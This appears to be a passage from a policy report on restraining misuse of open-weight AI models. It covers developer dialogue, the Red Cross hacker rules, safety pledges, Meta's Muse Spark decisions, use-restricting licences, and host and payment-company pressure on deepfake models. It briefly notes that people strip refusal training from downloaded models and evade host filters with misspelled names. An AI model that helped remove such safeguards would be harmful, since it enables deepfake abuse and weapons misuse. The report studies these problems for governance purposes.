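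EleutherAI's hypothetical model has about 500 times as many weights as Kimi K3, but newer training methods can produce dangerous abilities at much smaller sizes. EleutherAI probably didn't mean the number as a fixed limit. Still, if developers say only that they won't release a model "if it's dangerous", each can decide what counts as dangerous after the model is finished, when it has strong reasons to publish. If they name a test result that would stop a release, the other side can check it. The two sides also need to keep talking, because a promise about one model doesn't cover the next.

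### When a conversation changes a release

It is harder to tell whether meetings and joint statements had any effect than to count them. For open-weight models, any effect should show in what the developer publishes, when, or to whom. The software company Salesforce, for instance, tested a responsible publication process that drew on discussions at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. It then published its language model CTRL with an analysis of the model's social implications. The analysis may have been useful, but people who wanted to misuse the model could still download it.

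Chinese open-weight developers are now among the most important people to talk to because their models are near the frontier. Much of this contact is unofficial. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, bring together scientists from China and other countries, who can discuss dangers without negotiating for a government. These scientists can supply evidence and make a cautious decision more respectable. But most of them do not decide what a company releases, so they have to persuade the people who do.

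Z.ai helped set the standards for its own releases through a joint framework with Concordia AI. The company is probably more willing to follow these standards because its staff have already said what they consider practical. It could also steer them towards what it already intended to do.

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest case so far of a developer altering a release. Z.ai changed both the release date and the first recipients, an approach that resembled the framework's middle tier. But the resemblance doesn't establish that the collaboration caused the delay. Z.ai could have been following American companies that had restricted their best hacking models, or trying to stay on good terms with a government that was drafting export controls. The announcement was also good advertising because it presented the model to customers as powerful enough to be worth holding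 back.

Z.ai lost little by delaying its release for two weeks. A longer delay while rivals were gaining customers would be stronger evidence that it had changed its priorities, and so would stating in advance which test results would lead it to keep the weights private. If Concordia's Gabriel Wagner was right that Z.ai's delay had no precedent in China, then DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had not publicly delayed a release on safety grounds by then, whatever their staff had said about misuse in meetings. They may have made quieter changes, such as removing material from training data, but outsiders would struggle to notice these or trace them to a conversation.

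The next step is therefore to ask these companies to give outside testers a model before publishing it and to agree beforehand on a result that would trigger a delay. A developer can accept this without conceding that open weights are bad in general, and the people who asked can see whether it kept its word.

### Promises from armed groups

People who already do harm are harder to persuade, but humanitarian organisations talk to some of them regularly. Geneva Call, a non-profit, asks armed groups to sign commitments to humanitarian rules, such as a ban on landmines, and then monitors whether they comply.

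The method suits groups that resemble governments in some ways. Their commanders can give orders and punish fighters who disobey. Many care about their reputation because they want recognition abroad or support from the people under their control. They also operate in physical places, where monitors can talk to residents and look for mines. This monitoring can help show whether a group signed only for publicity.

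Few people who misuse AI control territory that a monitor could visit, and a modified model running in someone's home leaves no visible trace on the land. An online group with a recognisable leader is more like an armed group, and the Red Cross tested a way of engaging such groups in 2023.

### The Red Cross rules for civilian hackers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thousands of volunteers on both sides joined online groups to attack the enemy's computers. Many used simple methods, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. They disrupted banks, pharmacies, hospitals and railways, sometimes only briefly. In October 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published eight rules for such volunteers.

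The ICRC's *Eight rules for “civilian hackers” during war* forbids cyberattacks on civilian objects and any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities. Hackers must not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately. They must not attack anything people need to survive, such as drinking water, or anything that could release dangerous forces, such as dams. When they plan an attack on a military target, they must do everything feasible to limit harm to civilians. The remaining rules forbid threats meant to terrorise civilians and incitement to break the laws of war, and require hackers to comply even if the enemy does not.

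The eight rules restate existing law. In *Civilian hackers in war*, Rodenhäuser (2026), a legal adviser at the Red Cross, argues that the underlying obligations bind private individuals and that, for most of the rules, a violation may be a war crime. He also points out that hackers who take a direct part in a conflict risk losing their protection as civilians, so an army might attack them with missiles as well as malware. A volunteer who thinks hacking is a safe way to help may not know this, and learning it could discourage him even if he doesn't care about the rules.

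Tidy (2023) reported in *Rules of engagement issued to hacktivists after chaos* that the Red Cross had begun sending the rules directly to hacking groups. The first replies were discouraging. Killnet, a pro-Russian group with 90,000 followers on Telegram, asked "Why should I listen to the Red Cross?", according to Computing's *Red Cross publishes hacktivist rules of engagement*. Anonymous Sudan, which claimed to defend Sudan and Islam but which many people linked to Russia, called the rules "not viable" and said its cause made breaking them unavoidable.

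Some hackers objected to the Red Cross itself. The Record's *‘War has no rules’* recounts that a pro-Ukrainian group, Hdr0, replaced the front page of the Russian Red Cross's website with a message saying the organisation had no authority to establish anything. An Anonymous channel demanded that the Red Cross first explain its position on its branches in Russia and Belarus, which the channel accused of helping to abduct Ukrainian children. Sean Townsend of the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance made a more substantial argument, that disabling civilian infrastructure with a cyberattack is far more humane than bombing it. That comparison is no defence under the rules, which prohibit both kinds of attack on a hospital. But a hacker who believes it might already see himself as the restrained party, and an appeal to his conscience might not get far.

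Within days, the two largest groups gave more favourable answers. Killnet's leader, known as Killmilk, told the BBC (*Ukraine cyber-conflict*) that he agreed to the rules and hoped this would be Killnet's "first step" to peace. The IT Army of Ukraine, with 160,000 members on its Telegram channel, promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules", even though this might put it at a disadvantage. Its spokesman added that healthcare had long been off limits. The BBC predicted a major reduction in attacks, and The Conversation (2023) reported that the rules were gaining acceptance.

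### What the hackers did next

Killmilk announced on Telegram on 6 October that he accepted the Red Cross's rules for hacktivists. On 11 October Killnet claimed attacks on several European airports, according to QuoIntelligence's *Analysis of The Red Cross’ Rules Of Engagement For Hacktivists* (2023), which reproduces the post. Killnet and a subgroup also attacked banks, and Killnet joined attacks on Israeli targets after war broke out there. QuoIntelligence interpreted the pledge as another attempt to show off and expected attacks on civilian targets to continue.

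QuoIntelligence sells security services, and hacking groups often exaggerate what they have done, so the airport post is poor evidence of damage. It still shows that the group wasn't trying to appear compliant, because it boasted of attacking civilian airports five days after promising not to attack civilian objects.

Killnet could have argued that taking an airport's website offline for a few hours was not an "attack". In the law of war, the term means an operation likely to injure people or to damage, disable or destroy something, and lawyers can disagree about whether a brief outage qualifies. Rodenhäuser says that even operations below this threshold may not simply target civilian objects. Rules for AI misuse would have the same difficulty, because people who promise not to use a model for "attacks" or "serious harm" will have their own ideas of what those words cover.

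The IT Army is a less clear case. Rodenhäuser quotes its mission as including "blocking vital financial, infrastructural and government services" in Russia, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on attacking civilian objects. But the group had promised only its best efforts, and its rule against attacking healthcare predated the Red Cross's initiative. Dialogue may be better at strengthening a rule that a group already has than at introducing one that conflicts with its main activity.

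A year later, legal scholar Samuel White reviewed the initiative in the Lieber Institute's *One Year On* and found that ethical hackers and security professionals had discussed the rules, but many of the people conducting attacks either didn't know about them or didn't care. He called the rules "more of a guidepost than a guardrail." One reason he gives is that hackers rarely see the people they hurt. Someone who makes a fraudulent voice recording or publishes a modified model may also never meet a victim.

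The pledges lacked most of what makes a signed commitment effective. Killmilk got international press coverage as soon as he agreed, before he had done anything. Nobody had arranged to check his conduct or to tell the public if he broke his word. As Killnet's founder he could speak for the group, but he didn't command its 90,000 Telegram followers the way an officer commands soldiers. The Red Cross may also have been the wrong counterpart for some groups. White notes that governments encourage certain patriotic hackers and even give them lists of targets, so an official could probably restrain them more effectively. The Red Cross did include four obligations for states, among them a duty to prevent violations by hackers on their territory, but QuoIntelligence found no government that had publicly responded.

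### Which AI misusers might listen

Hacktivists want an audience to think their cause is just, and a negotiator can appeal to that. The same is true of some people who remove safeguards from models, such as Weidmann. Asking him to stop would probably fail, but he might agree to a narrower request, such as to leave the safeguards on a model with unusual abilities in biology, because he could do so without giving up his political views. Venice could also agree to this without giving up its views, and it has more to lose than he does.

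Criminals who use AI for extortion offer much less basis for dialogue. They hide their identities, and they earn their income by doing harm, so restraint would mean giving up the business. They also don't share a set of rules with their victims. The laws of war cover hackers only when their actions are connected to an armed conflict, and Rodenhäuser says that fraud and ransomware purely for personal gain fall outside them. Ordinary criminal law does apply, but these criminals already know they are breaking it. Police sometimes have reason to talk to a criminal, for instance to recover stolen data, but they are then negotiating over a particular crime rather than trying to establish restraint.

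People who make sexual deepfakes are often anonymous too, but some gather in communities with administrators. For instance, someone could have addressed as a group the Discord users who rescued Civitai's banned models. An administrator could forbid requests for images of classmates or colleagues and remove people who ask for them, but has little reason to do so if such images attract members. A community that already refuses certain requests is more promising, because an outsider can ask it to enforce its own rule.

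Influence-for-hire firms can be reached because they have managers and bank accounts. But their clients pay for deception, so talking to a firm is likely to work only if it expects to be exposed or prosecuted otherwise. Extremists vary more. An organised movement might care what its supporters think of a particular method, while a lone member of a chat room has no authority over anyone and may be impossible to find. For most misusers, then, talking to whoever supplies the model seems a better use of time than talking to the person abusing it.

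Critics object that talking to such groups gives them status, and Killnet's behaviour supports this objection. On 5 October the group shared press coverage of its refusal with its followers, and the next day it attracted more attention by agreeing. A relatively crude hacking group had appeared in the news as a party to the laws of war. An AI company that publicly invited a maker of unrestricted models to negotiate would likewise suggest that the maker's approval mattered, and others might cause trouble to get an invitation.

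The Red Cross can reply that it offered hackers no privileges. Its rules applied to them whether or not they agreed, and it warned them in the same document that they could face prosecution. Refusing all contact also loses the chance to reach people who don't know the law or haven't heard the best argument against what they are doing. Leahy expected OpenAI to ignore him or treat him as an enemy, and he was much more willing to listen when it did neither.

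Much of the status a group gains from talks comes from publicity, which the two sides can postpone. A mediator can contact the group privately, make one specific request and agree on how to tell whether the group has complied. If the group wants public credit, the mediator can give it after several months of good conduct. This wouldn't have satisfied Killmilk, who seems to have wanted the headline more than the agreement, but it would have exposed that preference before the BBC announced a de-escalation.

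## Public pledges and licence terms

Killmilk made his pledge in public, but nobody had arranged to check whether he kept it. A pledge can bind someone without the help of law if it meets three conditions. The signatory has to name a behaviour precisely enough that others can recognise a breach. Outsiders need a way to detect one, such as a published test result. And the signatory has to lose something it values if it breaks the pledge, perhaps customers, staff or the patience of a regulator. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" fails the first condition, because almost any conduct is compatible with it.

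Pledges cover the conduct of the developer, host or scientist who signs, while licences are meant to extend conditions to everyone who later downloads the model.

### What the signatories promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024). They promised to keep the risks from their models below certain thresholds. The news service MLex (2025) says they were also expected to share what they had done before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

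In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025). They pledged to set up risk-management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, 2024, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents).

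Scientists who design proteins with AI made their own pledge in 2024, after a summit at the University of Washington in October 2023. They promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. This leaves each scientist to judge their own project, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse. They also promised to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standards for biosecurity screening, as the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* explains. The promise about DNA is unusually precise and can be checked against a laboratory's invoices. It also applies at a useful point, since a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

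The fourth pledge concerns AI-generated sexual abuse material and other sexual harm to children. Thorn (2024), a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, launched it in April 2024 with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. The signatories, which include the model host Civitai and the image-model developer Stability AI, accepted principles for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models.

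The pledges differ in how far they cover open weights. The Decoder reports that the protein designers generally favour open access but accept that some systems with unresolved risks should have restricted access. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* covers the release and distribution of models, so a company's promise extends to publishing weights. AGORA's summary of the Chinese commitments mentions testing and transparency but no limit on publication. The Seoul thresholds can restrain open release only if a company considers what people might do to its model once they have the weights. If it measures the risk with all its safeguards running on its own servers, it learns little about the risk of the published weights.

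### Who stayed outside

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories in Seoul. MLex reports that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not join. DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign the Chinese commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment takes as a sign of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers.

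That consensus may make each developer more willing to hold back, but two lists of general promises don't amount to the shared standard that the ten developers in the worked example needed. DeepSeek and Meta could each keep its promises and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe to publish.

The protein designers signed as individuals. More than 170 leaders of research teams had signed by the end of 2024, including David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design that year. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, weren't among the early signatories, according to GeekWire. Google pointed to its own AI principles instead. Even when staff signed, their employer may have promised nothing. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), for example, describes several of the company's senior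 people as "individual signatories". A scientist who keeps such a promise can refuse to work on a dangerous model, but the company can give the work to someone else.

In March 2025, Thorn (2025) named 11 companies that had accepted the child-safety principles. The most conspicuous absence was Hugging Face, a model host. If one host makes a pledge and a larger host doesn't, models can move to the larger host. Deepfake models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, which shows how quickly this can happen, although those models reproduced real people generally and the principles deal only with children.

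### Who reported back

The child-safety pledge has the clearest reporting arrangement. Every signatory agreed to report its progress regularly, and Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports. According to Thorn's third progress report, by its researcher Rebecca Portnoff, Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke, which joined in July 2024, report quarterly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI chose to report annually. Three comparatively small companies therefore accepted closer scrutiny than some of the richest companies in the world, which could easily have afforded quarterly reports.

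The companies supply the information themselves, which limits what the reports can prove. The reports are still useful because a former employee or a journalist could expose a host that lies about running a specific check, a risk that a vague promise doesn't create. They also give Thorn something to ask about every few months, whereas most public attention to a pledge ends a day or two after the signing.

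The evidence on the Chinese commitments is weaker. DeepSeek released one of the world's best open models in January 2025, about a month after signing, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that users could easily get around an earlier version's safeguards. This may not have been a breach, since the company had promised testing and transparency rather than restraint. According to a reader's comment on an AI Frontiers article, which is thin evidence, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had implemented the commitments. If that's right, they reported seven months after signing, which compares well with many Western pledges.

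The protein designers promised to review their commitments regularly. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders that came from a follow-up workshop in January 2025. The workshop shows that the group stayed active, but not whether anyone changed where they bought DNA.

### Meta's own rule

Meta signed the Seoul commitments and set out its thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company first rates a model as if it had no safeguards. The rating is "high" if deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a small group of unskilled people make a biological weapon. Meta may deploy a model rated "high" only if it adds safeguards, tests them and finds that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". When it announced the framework, Meta said these standards apply to both open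 and hosted releases.

For years Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which made it the most important open-weight developer in the United States. It departed from that practice on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a hosted model. The accompanying *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April.

Meta rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It lowered the rating by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who persisted in making them, and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. The detection and monitoring run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded copy would have neither. The copy would still be trained to refuse, but hundreds of people on Hugging Face already know how to remove this kind of safeguard. Meta also didn't test whether someone could retrain the model for harm, because it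 assumed that users would have no access to the weights.

On this evidence, Meta's own rule didn't permit it to publish the weights in April. This constraint is useful because an outsider can work it out from two public documents. Outsiders couldn't do the same for Meta's open releases of 2025, because Meta published no assessment with them.

The danger may not be why Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models didn't add new levels of risk. Meta also had strong commercial reasons not to give its competitors the first result of its recent spending on AI. Llama had a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had since paid $14.3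 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts.

Meta's test results also complicate the safety explanation. The company compared how well Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models could get past the practical obstacles to an attack.

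| Obstacles tested | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

One open model was therefore about as dangerous as Muse Spark on these tests, and anyone could already download it, so publishing Muse Spark might have added little marginal risk. But Meta's framework uses a stricter baseline, which counts a catastrophe as new if people couldn't cause it using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Meta therefore can't justify a release by pointing to another company's open model. This avoids the drifting baseline described earlier.

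### Meta publishes again

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private use on a person's own computer. The same day Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

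Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the change in an essay, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that open models were critical to competing with DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted the announcement as a new attempt to rescue a struggling strategy and a way to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic.

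Ars Technica expected the larger model within a few weeks, but it took nine. On 15 October Meta published the model, which has 816 billion weights and is described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that Meta said the model had passed its release criteria. By then Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

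Commercial interest explains the timing of these decisions better than safety does. Meta withheld its best model in April, when it had no better model to keep for itself. It published a version in October, when it did have a better model and Chinese developers were winning over the programmers who used to build on Llama. Safety may well explain some of the changes Meta made to the model in between. Both motives favoured withholding the model in April, so we can't infer from that decision which one Meta would follow if they conflicted. A better test would be a case where Meta badly wanted to publish a model but withheld it because of its own threshold.

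If safety did decide the matter, Meta needs to explain how a model from a family it had rated high risk became safe to publish in six months. Extra training could explain it, provided the effects last when someone deliberately retrains the model. Meta's framework requires the company to update its safety report promptly when a hosted model becomes open. Such an update should above all include the experiment Meta left out in April, in which the model is retrained to cause harm.

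A rule like this is also weak because the company applies it to itself. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and one executive who works under him share the power to set a model's risk rating and approve its deployment. So Wang both explains the company's release strategy to the press and helps decide whether a release is safe. Meta can also revise the framework, which it reviews at least once a year. The pledge would be much more credible if someone outside the company applied the threshold.

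### Licences that forbid uses

A behavioural-use licence lets people use a model on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes. The best-known family, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), dates from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues for such licences on the grounds that ethical guidelines for AI are usually unenforceable, but a developer can turn them into licence clauses and sue anyone who breaks them. The developer chooses which uses to forbid, based on its own view of what its system could do, without waiting for a legislature.

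Forbidden uses therefore vary between models, and a medical model may need restrictions that would make no sense for an image generator. Microsoft's list of forbidden uses for VibeVoice is an example of terms that suit a speech model. But Microsoft put the list on the model card and released the model under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions. If Microsoft had used a licence with conditions on redistribution, it would at least have had grounds for a complaint against re-uploaders who ignored them.

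In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with licences that restrict how they may be used, as of the end of 2023. The models include BLOOM and Llama 2, which generate text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. Many of the 40,000 are probably modified versions of a few famous models and inherited their terms, so far fewer developers likely chose a restrictive licence themselves. McDuff and colleagues also interviewed people about the licences and compared their clauses. They conclude that developers should standardise the terms but leave room for special restrictions in fields such as medicine. They argue that a different list for every model confuses users and makes the terms less effective.

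Meta has moved in the other direction. It attached use restrictions to Llama 2 but released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that places no limits on what people use a model for. Companies like permissive licences because their lawyers already know them, so a developer that keeps strict terms risks losing users to one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to drop them. Developers face similar competitive pressure in release decisions generally.

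### How the terms get lost

Suppose a company publishes a model with use restrictions, a volunteer modifies it, and a start-up puts the modified model into an app. The restrictions reach the start-up only if the original licence requires the volunteer to pass them on and the volunteer does so. If the volunteer labels the modified model "MIT", the start-up may never learn of the restrictions. The volunteer probably had no right to remove them, so the start-up could be breaking a licence it has never seen.

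Restrictive licence terms often disappear when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's makers dropped the restrictive clauses by using a permissive licence. The other cases aren't all successes, because some of the models may have had no restrictions to lose, and a project can copy the terms without anyone obeying them.

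Most of the people responsible are probably careless rather than hostile. Someone who wants to abuse a model has little reason to publish an application with a tidy licence file. Jewitt and colleagues also built a program that checks almost 200 licence clauses against one another, and found that it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Better tools could therefore preserve many of the terms that now get lost. A host could run a check like this when someone uploads a modified model, and ask the uploader to restore any missing terms.

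Enforcement is harder to automate. The developer that granted the licence would normally have to bring the case, because a woman whose face appears in a deepfake isn't a party to the licence between the developer and the person who made the deepfake. She may have other legal claims, but not under the licence. The developer often can't learn of a breach on someone's own computer, and it may not want to sue anyway because a lawsuit could frighten away other users. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to one.

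### What a licence does to the law-abiding

Critics object that licences bind only people who obey the law, and they are right about the worst misusers. The man who extorted hospitals with stolen data was already committing serious crimes, so licence terms would not have deterred him. A licence also would not stop Weidmann, who rejects such restrictions on principle, from offering a tool that other people run on their own machines.

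But much misuse depends on people who do worry about lawsuits. If the original model's licence had forbidden removing its safeguards, Venice.ai and its investors would have had to consider what a claim might cost before the company commissioned a modified version. A start-up that hopes to be bought has a similar concern, because the buyer's lawyers will ask what licences its product depends on. Such a clause would affect Venice's thousands of customers through the company, without anyone having to find them.

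Licence terms matter more as models grow, because fewer people can run the models themselves. Meta says that Muse Spark Open can run on two Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Most people don't have those, but they can use the model through companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. These companies have addresses, bank accounts and contracts with customers, so a developer can require them to forbid certain uses and close the accounts of people who break the rule. A licence has much less effect on the small image models that people use to make deepfakes, because those run on an ordinary gaming computer.

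Licences also help with hosts, because a clear breach gives a host a reason to remove a file without relying on its own opinion of the content. For that purpose, a short clause is better than a long list of unethical uses, because a host can see that an uploader has advertised a model as having its safeguards removed but can't see whether someone will later use the model to deceive a voter.

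## Pressure through model hosts and payment companies

Hosts also remove files for reasons other than licence breaches. In 2025 Civitai deleted at least 50,000 image models that reproduced the likeness of real people. 404 Media attributes the deletions to pressure from card payment processors, which didn't want to be linked to sexual images made without consent.

Hosts and payment companies are intermediaries that supply services developers and misusers need but can't easily provide for themselves. Thousands of people can adapt an image model at home, but few can store millions of large files, deliver them quickly to strangers and rank them in search results, and fewer still can take card payments. Intermediaries also have names, addresses and contracts, so a regulator, journalist or supplier can reach them even when the uploader is known only by a pseudonym.

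Pressure on model hosts can matter because the supply of harmful image models is concentrated. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose variants people get largely from a few sites, including Civitai. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that hosts prohibit or restrict. Of the models they found, 79% were on Civitai or CivArchive, which indexes models stored elsewhere.

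Intermediaries have suppliers who can also apply pressure. Civitai offered an image generator on its site, but another company, OctoML, ran it on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives had said the company was generating images for Civitai that "could be categorized as child pornography." After 404 Media's investigation, both companies introduced new measures against abuse. OctoML was well placed to enforce them because it could see and refuse each request.

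### From report to re-upload

Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to report files for removal, so a file nobody recognises tends to stay up. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories (folders of files) that CivArchive sends its visitors to. Of these, 62% had no description and another 18% had an empty one, so a woman who searched the site for her own name would not find a model of her face among them.

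A reviewer then compares the file with the host's rules. Running every model would be slow, so the reviewer probably relies on the model's name, description and sample images. Uploaders can disguise all three. Wang and colleagues found 66 models with deliberately misspelled names, which can get past keyword filters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a similar gap in Civitai's rules before the ban. The site forbade sexual images of real people, but an uploader could publish a model able to make them as long as the sample images followed the rule.

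If the file breaks a rule, the host can label it, restrict access to it, delete it or close the uploader's account. A label warns visitors but leaves the file available. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a slightly stronger measure on Civitai pages where users offered payment for a new model. Some requests for a real person's likeness carried a notice that allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and gave the person or their lawyer a way to ask for the page's removal. This leaves the person responsible for requesting removal, though they may never learn that the page exists.

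Anyone who kept a copy of a deleted model can upload it again. People who saved models from Civitai uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate website to help others find them. Visitors can search the website by a model's old name, old address or hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) to see what the model does and get a link to the new copy.

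Identical files have identical hashes, so if Civitai shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could automatically block exact copies. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of sharing. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a determined re-uploader could get around the block. It would still stop people who don't bother to alter the file, and it wouldn't depend on a victim finding the model's new page.

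### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Nearly half of all the models that Wang and colleagues dated to that April are copies that CivArchive recorded the next day. This looks more like an archivist running a program than thousands of developers choosing a new host, though Wang and colleagues call it a migration. Every model they found on CivArchive is a copy or a link to one. Developers hardly left Civitai. In April they published 451 new models there of the kinds Wang and colleagues tracked, and in May they published 446.

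In May, Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as the payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the payment companies were only part of the reason. Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz, at $5 for 5,000, which users spend on the site and use to tip one another. The payment companies had influence that the site's critics lacked, because a site like this loses much of its income if it can't accept cards.

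The people who made the models had much less money at stake. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that users had tipped the makers of 34,439 celebrity models about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents a model, so cutting off the makers' payments would have changed little. Pressure from the card companies worked because the site needed money, even though most of its uploaders apparently had other motives.

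Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before removing their models. This was fair to people who had broken no rule when they uploaded them, but it also gave archivists time to copy everything. The archivists' Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. At least 5,000 models reappeared there, about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The share that survived was probably higher, because the archivists were still uploading and some users had surely kept private copies. The ban still helped, because it made most of the models harder to find.

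Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The following week, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasted the company's conduct with its executives' earlier article calling non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice". Bad publicity seems to have changed Hugging Face's behaviour less than pressure from card companies changed Civitai's. Hugging Face's paying customers are mostly organisations that want somewhere to store their models, so payment companies have less reason to object.

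### The end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, created in 2018, let people upload and watch sexual deepfake videos. CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support* explains that people could also buy and sell custom videos on its forums, some depicting people with no public presence. The site closed in early May 2025. Its closure notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), said that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that lost data had made it impossible to continue.

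This case shows that a site can depend completely on one supplier. It is weaker evidence that pressure works, because the notice didn't include the supplier's name or reasons. The supplier may have acted on a complaint, feared a new law or had an ordinary dispute over a bill. The site might also have found another supplier if it had kept its data.

Still, a marketplace is harder to replace than a collection of models. An archivist can copy 5,000 files in an afternoon, but buyers and sellers have to find each other again and decide whether to trust a new site that might be a fraud or a police operation. MrDeepfakes warned in its notice that any site claiming to be its successor would be fake.

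### What the counts measure

Several groups have counted harmful models on hosts. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) and Hawkins and colleagues both surveyed Civitai before the ban. Others looked at several hosts or at language models.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024 | 34,439 |
| *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* | Civitai models flagged as depicting a real person, out of 221,304 | 33,804 |
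| Wang and colleagues | Image models advertised for uses that some host restricts, on eight sites, to May 2026 | 23,947 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Language models without safeguards on Hugging Face, to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Language models without safeguards on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026, leaving out repackaged copies | 3,471 |

The two counts of real people on Civitai agree closely. Civitai later deleted more models than either survey had found, but new uploads could explain most of the difference. In December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, and at that rate they would have added about 12,000 more by the end of May.

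The models Hawkins and colleagues counted had 14.9 million downloads. This figure doesn't measure the number of images or victims, because a downloaded model can produce thousands of images or none, and the same person may download dozens of models. The "Celebrity" tag doesn't establish that a model was for pornography either. Only 0.2% of the models were also tagged "nude", though uploaders had good reason to avoid that word, and 14.5% were tagged "sexy". The best evidence of a sexual purpose is probably the choice of subjects. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman and one depicted a man. Some of the people in the full set weren't celebrities in the ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

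Wang and colleagues' larger category needs more caution because they treated a use as harmful if any one of seven hosts prohibited or restricted it. About 76% of their models are sexual and 38% imitate characters or other protected work, with some overlap. Only 935 models involve the likeness of real people. The most common use, sexualised poses and props, breaks the rules of only three of the seven hosts. Many of the models therefore probably didn't break the rules of the site that hosted them, and a good number would be legal in many countries.

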